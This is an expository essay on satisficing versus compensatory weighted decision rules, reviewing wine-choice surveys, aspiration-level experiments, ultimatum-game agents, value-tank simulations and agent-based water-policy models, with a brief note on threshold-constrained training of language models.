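Suppose an observer learns only that the council adopted Subsidy. The council may have used Simon's rule, the thresholded lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects, since all three pick Subsidy. It may also have used the weighted satisficing rule and considered Subsidy first. If the council adopted Tariff, it may have maximised the weighted sum, or used the weighted satisficing rule and considered Tariff first. The observer can't separate these explanations without knowing the order in which the council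 considered the policies.

Even with a full record of what the council accepted and refused, an observer couldn't work out the separate aspiration levels behind an uncapped weighted rule, because the levels affect the verdicts only through their weighted sum, 59. Under Simon's rule the separate levels do affect the verdicts, and an observer can recover the levels most easily when only a few of them are demanding.

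For example, suppose the council judges 100 policies whose four scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100. If it requires at least 80 for health and at least 10 for each of the other values, about 15 policies pass. All of them score at least 80 for health, while many of the rejected policies do well on the other three values, so the observer can see roughly where the level for health lies. If the council requires at least 80 on all four values, the chance that any policy passes is about 15%, so the observer will probably see 100 refusals and be unable to tell which levels caused them.

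### Choosing wine with and without a known order

Sandorf and colleagues looked for satisficing in an online wine survey they ran in the United Kingdom in January 2020. They described each bottle by seven attributes, including price, grape and country of origin, and drew the bottles at random for each person. Three groups, of 554, 541 and 518 people, saw three, six or nine bottles at once and could also buy none. A fourth group of 424 people revealed up to nine bottles one at a time and could choose any they had revealed.

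When nine bottles appeared together, people chose the leftmost one 12% of the time and the rightmost one 5% of the time. A satisficer who reads from left to right would produce this pattern, but so would a maximiser who pays less attention to the end of the row.

The statistical results show how hard it is to distinguish satisficing from maximising. Sandorf and colleagues compared models by their log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the observed choices. In the nine-bottle group, adding a satisficing threshold to a maximising model that ignored position raised the log-likelihood by more than 180 units. When they gave the maximising model a separate adjustable bonus for each position in the row, adding the threshold raised it by only 0.002 units. The estimated threshold was now so high that hardly any bottle could reach it, so the satisficing model became a maximising one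 again.

The threshold did better in the group that revealed bottles one at a time, where the order was known, improving the fit by 27 units even after the model allowed for position. In nearly 60% of this group's choices, people took the last option they had revealed and left the rest unseen, as a satisficer would. However, in just over half of those cases they had decided to buy nothing without looking at any bottles, perhaps because they were satisfied with what they had at home or just wanted to finish the survey. A little over a quarter of this group's choices therefore look like satisficing among actual bottles.

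Satisficing is hard to detect from choices, even when simulated agents follow the rule perfectly. Sandorf and colleagues simulated agents who took the first option above a threshold and maximised if no option passed it. The satisficing model correctly predicted at most about 2 percentage points more of these choices than a maximising model when there were two options, and about 8 points more when there were 50.

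The difference can still matter to a shopkeeper. A shopkeeper with room for three inexpensive bottles who ordered stock using one version of the maximising model would earn £3.68 per customer if customers satisfice. Ordering with the satisficing model would earn £3.79 instead, and it would lose nothing if customers maximise.

The wine study by Sandorf and colleagues can't show whether people let good attributes make up for bad ones, because its model assumes they do. The model applies its threshold to a bottle's total utility, so a low price can offset an unpopular grape. Sandorf and colleagues also describe a model by González-Valdés and Ortúzar that accepts an option only if every attribute is satisfactory, but they did not fit it to the wine data. Comparing the two models on choices made in a known order would come closer to testing whether people make these trade-offs.

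### How people compare options

Researchers can also record what people look at before they choose. In their review, Goh and Stevens distinguish two ways of processing the same information. Someone choosing between a small drink for $3.50 and a large one for $3.75 may judge each drink as a whole and then compare the judgements. Or she may compare the prices, find them similar, then compare the sizes and choose the larger drink.

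Goh and Stevens report that models of the second kind can predict choices better in some situations, such as when there are many options, and that records of eye and mouse movements support this. This evidence counts against the weighted rule as a description of those choices, because the rule requires an overall judgement of each option. It also counts against Simon's rule, because his job seeker finishes assessing one job before turning to the next. It is therefore hard to tell from where people look which of these two rules they use.

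One model in the review resembles the weighted rule more closely than its classification suggests. In Claudia González-Vallejo's *proportional difference* model, a person compares two options on each attribute, adds up the advantages of one, subtracts its disadvantages and checks the result against a threshold. Advantages can make up for disadvantages, as surpluses do for shortfalls in the weighted rule. But the person measures them against the other option instead of an aspiration level, so the model can't be used to judge whether a single option is good enough.

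People may also change rules within one decision. Stevens studied choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. He predicted individual choices better with a model in which people first check whether the amounts or the delays are similar, and weigh amount against delay only if that check doesn't settle the choice. Researchers who assume that each person uses one rule would miss this switch. A council might switch rules in the same way, applying the aggregate score only to policies that simpler comparisons had failed to separate.

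The evidence on when people stop looking is also mixed. According to Sandorf and colleagues, in one experiment that tracked choices over time, people under time pressure tended to take the first option that met their aspiration level. In an eye-tracking study, people kept looking after they had found a satisfactory product, perhaps to confirm their choice.

### Setting aspiration levels in the laboratory

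In *When and how to satisfice*, Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017) had people state their aspiration levels, which most studies have to infer from choices. They tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski about a person who knows only the lowest and highest payoffs that an action could bring. She can take an arbitrary action for free, pay a fee *K* to learn the best payoff, or pay a smaller fee *k* to ask whether any payoff reaches a level she names. She can ask again with a new level, paying *k* each time.

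Manski assumes that she wants to minimise her maximum *regret*, the most she could fall short of the best possible result. She should then always name the midpoint of the range still possible, because either answer cuts the range in half. She should keep asking as long as the next question would reduce the range by at least the fee for asking it.

Suppose payoffs lie between 1 and 100 and each question costs 10. The first three questions are worth asking because they reduce the range by 49.5, 24.75 and about 12.4, each more than the cost. A fourth would reduce it by only 6.2. After three questions she has paid 30 and may still be 12.4 short of the best payoff, so her maximum regret is 42.4. She should pay *K* to learn the best payoff outright only if *K* is no more than 42.4.

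Hey and colleagues gave 48 people at the University of York 100 such problems each. They generated the payoffs by a method meant to prevent anyone from assigning probabilities to them. In 56% of the 4,800 problems, people chose the kind of strategy the theory recommends.

| Theory recommends | Problems | People took a payoff without asking | People named a level | People paid for the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
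| taking a payoff without asking | 840 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| naming a level | 3,120 | 35% | 61% | 5% |
| paying for the best | 840 | 71% | 19% | 10% |

People paid for the best payoff far less often than the theory recommends. They also usually asked fewer questions than it recommends, and matched the recommended number in only 14% of the problems where it called for any.

The aspiration levels people named were closer to the theory. These levels rose almost one for one with the midpoint, though they tended to lie several points above it. They also varied a good deal, with a correlation of 0.54 between actual and recommended levels. People therefore seem to adjust their aspirations sensibly as they learn what is possible, even if they are worse at deciding whether a search is worth its cost.

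That conclusion depends on accepting Manski's standard. On average, people earned 31.8 experimental units per problem, while following the theory's recommendations would have earned them 24.3. Hey and colleagues paid participants according to their average earnings, and suggest that some may have been maximising expected income instead of minimising regret, in which case many of the departures from the theory were not mistakes.

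The experiment involved a single payoff, so participants did not have to decide whether a surplus on one value could make up for a shortfall on another. Its method could be extended to several values, though, because when participants state their aspiration levels, the researcher does not have to guess them.

### The missing test of compensation

None of these studies directly tests whether a surplus above one aspiration level makes up for a shortfall below another, and apparently no published experiment does. In a simple test, researchers could ask people for their aspiration levels and weights, then show them options one at a time and ask whether each is good enough.

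Suppose a participant has the council's importance weights and aspiration levels. The researchers show her three policies with the following scores for sustainability, health, affordability and convenience:

| Rule | 100, 60, 50, 40 | 100, 50, 50, 40 | 100, 50, 60, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped sum, *S* ≥ 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Sum with a cap of 10 points | accepts | rejects | accepts |
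| Uncapped sum with a floor of 60 for health | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Simon's rule | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Each rule gives a different pattern of answers. The capped rule accepts the last policy because affordability and convenience add credit that a larger surplus on sustainability could not. Each policy is asked about separately because someone who sees all three together may simply compare them with one another.

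Errors in the stated weights would be the main difficulty. If the participant really gave health a weight of 0.4 and split the remaining 0.6 among the other values in the same proportions as before, the uncapped sum would still accept all three policies, but the capped sum would reject all three, as Simon's rule would. The researchers would therefore need many policies with surpluses and shortfalls of different sizes.

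### Simulated players who weigh wealth against fairness

Researchers write the decision rules for simulated agents, so they can test whether a given rule produces behaviour like people's. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) did this for the ultimatum game in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*. In this game, one player demands a share of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and offers the rest to a second player. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Across several published experiments, people in their first round demanded 562 units on average and accepted 81% of offers.

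The simulated players, or agents, act on two values, wealth and fairness. Wealth rises in proportion to the money a player gets. Fairness is highest at an equal split and falls to zero if one player takes everything. Mercuur and colleagues considered giving each value a threshold, as in Simon's rule, but chose to weigh the values against each other because thresholds may leave several acceptable demands and a player needs to make just one.

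A plain weighted sum turned out to be unsuitable. Above an equal split, each extra unit of money demanded reduces fairness by twice as much as it increases wealth. An agent with a weighted sum therefore demands everything if wealth has more than twice the weight of fairness, and half if it has less, whereas people make many demands in between. Mercuur and colleagues got closer to this behaviour by giving less credit for further improvement on a value that is already well satisfied. Ignoring a constant in their formula, an agent that weights the two values equally then demands about 586. One value can still make up for the other, but the rate changes, much as it does when the council discounts surpluses.

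With this function, the agents demanded 561 on average and accepted 82% of offers, both within the range of uncertainty for the human figures. Agents that cared only about money and learned from experience accepted just 60%. The match is weaker evidence because Mercuur and colleagues chose the average and spread of the weights to best reproduce these same human figures. The agents also never change their behaviour, whereas people's demands rose slightly over ten rounds. Mixing them with agents that follow what others seem to expect gave a better match, but no mixture reproduced all the human results.

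Thresholds could also fit the average demand. An agent that requires half of the maximum wealth and 80% of the maximum fairness can accept any demand from 500 to 600, which includes the human average. To settle on one demand, it could choose 600, the most money the fairness threshold allows.

Developers can train a language model in a similar way, by maximising one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring the average of another, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. A common way to do this is to maximise the first reward plus *λ* times the second, raising *λ* until the second reward's average meets the threshold. Although *λ* looks like an importance weight, the threshold determines its size. Unlike with the aggregate score, extra helpfulness can't make up for average harmlessness below the threshold. But because the threshold applies to an average, very harmless answers to some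 questions can still offset harmful answers to others.

### Values as tanks that drain

The aggregate score applies to one state of affairs at one time. In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum model people who return to each of their values repeatedly. They use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes power, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and give each value a tank that holds from 0 to 100 units. The tank's level, *λ*, represents how satisfied the value is. It falls by 5 at every step and rises when the agent does something that serves the value.

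Each value also has an importance *τ* from 0 to 100, which serves as the target level for its tank. The priority of a value is its shortfall as a percentage of its target:

priority = 100 × (*τ* − *λ*)/*τ*

The agent acts for the value with the highest priority. (The printed formula selects the lowest number instead, which contradicts the surrounding explanation and is probably a slip.) The action adds (100 − *τ*) × *σ* to the tank, where *σ* is larger for actions with a greater effect. Important values therefore fill more slowly, and the agent has to attend to them more often.

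Suppose an agent has targets of 80 for power and 30 for universalism, both tanks are at 24, and every action has *σ* = 1.

| Step | Power: level | Power: priority | Universalism: level | Universalism: priority | Acts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 70% | 24 | 20% | power |
| 2 | 39 | 51% | 19 | 37% | power |
| 3 | 54 | 33% | 14 | 53% | universalism |
| 4 | 49 | 39% | 79 | −163% | power |

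At step 4, universalism is 49 points above its target and power is 31 below. With equal weights, an aggregate score would be positive, and the agent could treat its situation as good enough. In this model, however, the surplus only delays the next action for universalism, and the shortfall on power still determines what the agent does. An action that could serve two values also fills only the tank of the value the agent chose it for.

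Heidari and colleagues used the mechanism in a simulated fishing village, where residents choose jobs, organise or attend social events and decide whether to donate to the council. The researchers included four values and compared two settings over 1,000 steps, or about 21 years. Self-direction and tradition had a target of 50 in both settings.

When the targets were 80 for power and 30 for universalism, residents held as many commercial events as the model allowed, and fewer of them fished. When the targets were 20 for power and 70 for universalism, the village almost always had as many fishers as it could employ, and residents satisfied universalism partly by donating. Some of this follows directly from the design, since the modellers had listed fishing and donating as actions that serve universalism.

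A more informative, indirect effect was that more residents went to work outside the village, because fewer fishers meant less fish for the village factory and so fewer jobs there. This happened even though the values served by factory work and outside work were equally important. Heidari and colleagues present their results as charts of two settings and do not compare them with a real village, so these show how the mechanism can behave rather than how people behave.

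### Simulated water policies

The Barcelona group models choices like the one the water council faces. In an early, deliberately simple model, Perello-Moragues and Noriega simulated 30 years of farming along a river. Half the farmers were "productivist" and cared about money and having enough water for their crops. The other half were "environmentalist" and cared about the river and, to a lesser extent, money. Each year a farmer was either happy or unhappy, and unhappy productivists who were short of money sometimes ignored the limits on water use.

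The simulation compared two policies. A growth policy allowed each farmer 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare a year and let farms expand. A conservation policy allowed 1,000 cubic metres and no expansion. Under the growth policy, farmers' average wealth rose faster, but it was less evenly spread and the river repeatedly fell below the recommended flow. Perello-Moragues and Noriega reported money and flow separately and did not combine them, so their results do not show whether the extra wealth could make up for the damage to the river.

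They also varied the mix of farmers. When all the farmers were environmentalists, nearly half were happy under the growth policy, because they used little water although they could have used more. Adding productivists made the environmentalists unhappy, because the productivists drew more water and expanded their farms. A population of only productivists was never completely happy, even with loose limits, because their growing farms eventually needed more water than the river could supply. How well people accept a policy can therefore depend on what their neighbours do, which a council could not learn by asking each household for its weights.

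These runs cover part of the assessment that Noriega and Plaza later proposed, which tests effectiveness, adequacy and acceptability. Money and river flow measure how effectively each policy serves its own aims, and the share of happy farmers measures acceptability. The model has no separate measure of adequacy, which would require comparing the costs and side effects of different means. Perello-Moragues and Noriega suggested that policymakers could use the simulation to negotiate a limit on water use and that farmers could later press for changes, but they did not simulate either process.

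Perelló Moragues (2020), in *A value-based approach to agent-based simulation for policy assessment*, used the second of these ideas in a model of urban water. Besides households, the model includes a municipality, a water company, a social movement and three political parties, and it simulates how such groups change policy. Another model in the thesis covers the modernisation of irrigation in Spanish farming communities.

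The thesis requires every such model to specify which values matter, how to score them and how to combine the scores. A modeller may use satisficing thresholds for scoring and a weighted mean or a decision tree for combining, but the framework requires none of these. A modeller could therefore add the aggregate score to the framework and see which simulated policies pass, but would have to ask real residents about the same outcomes to find out whether the score reflects what they consider good enough.
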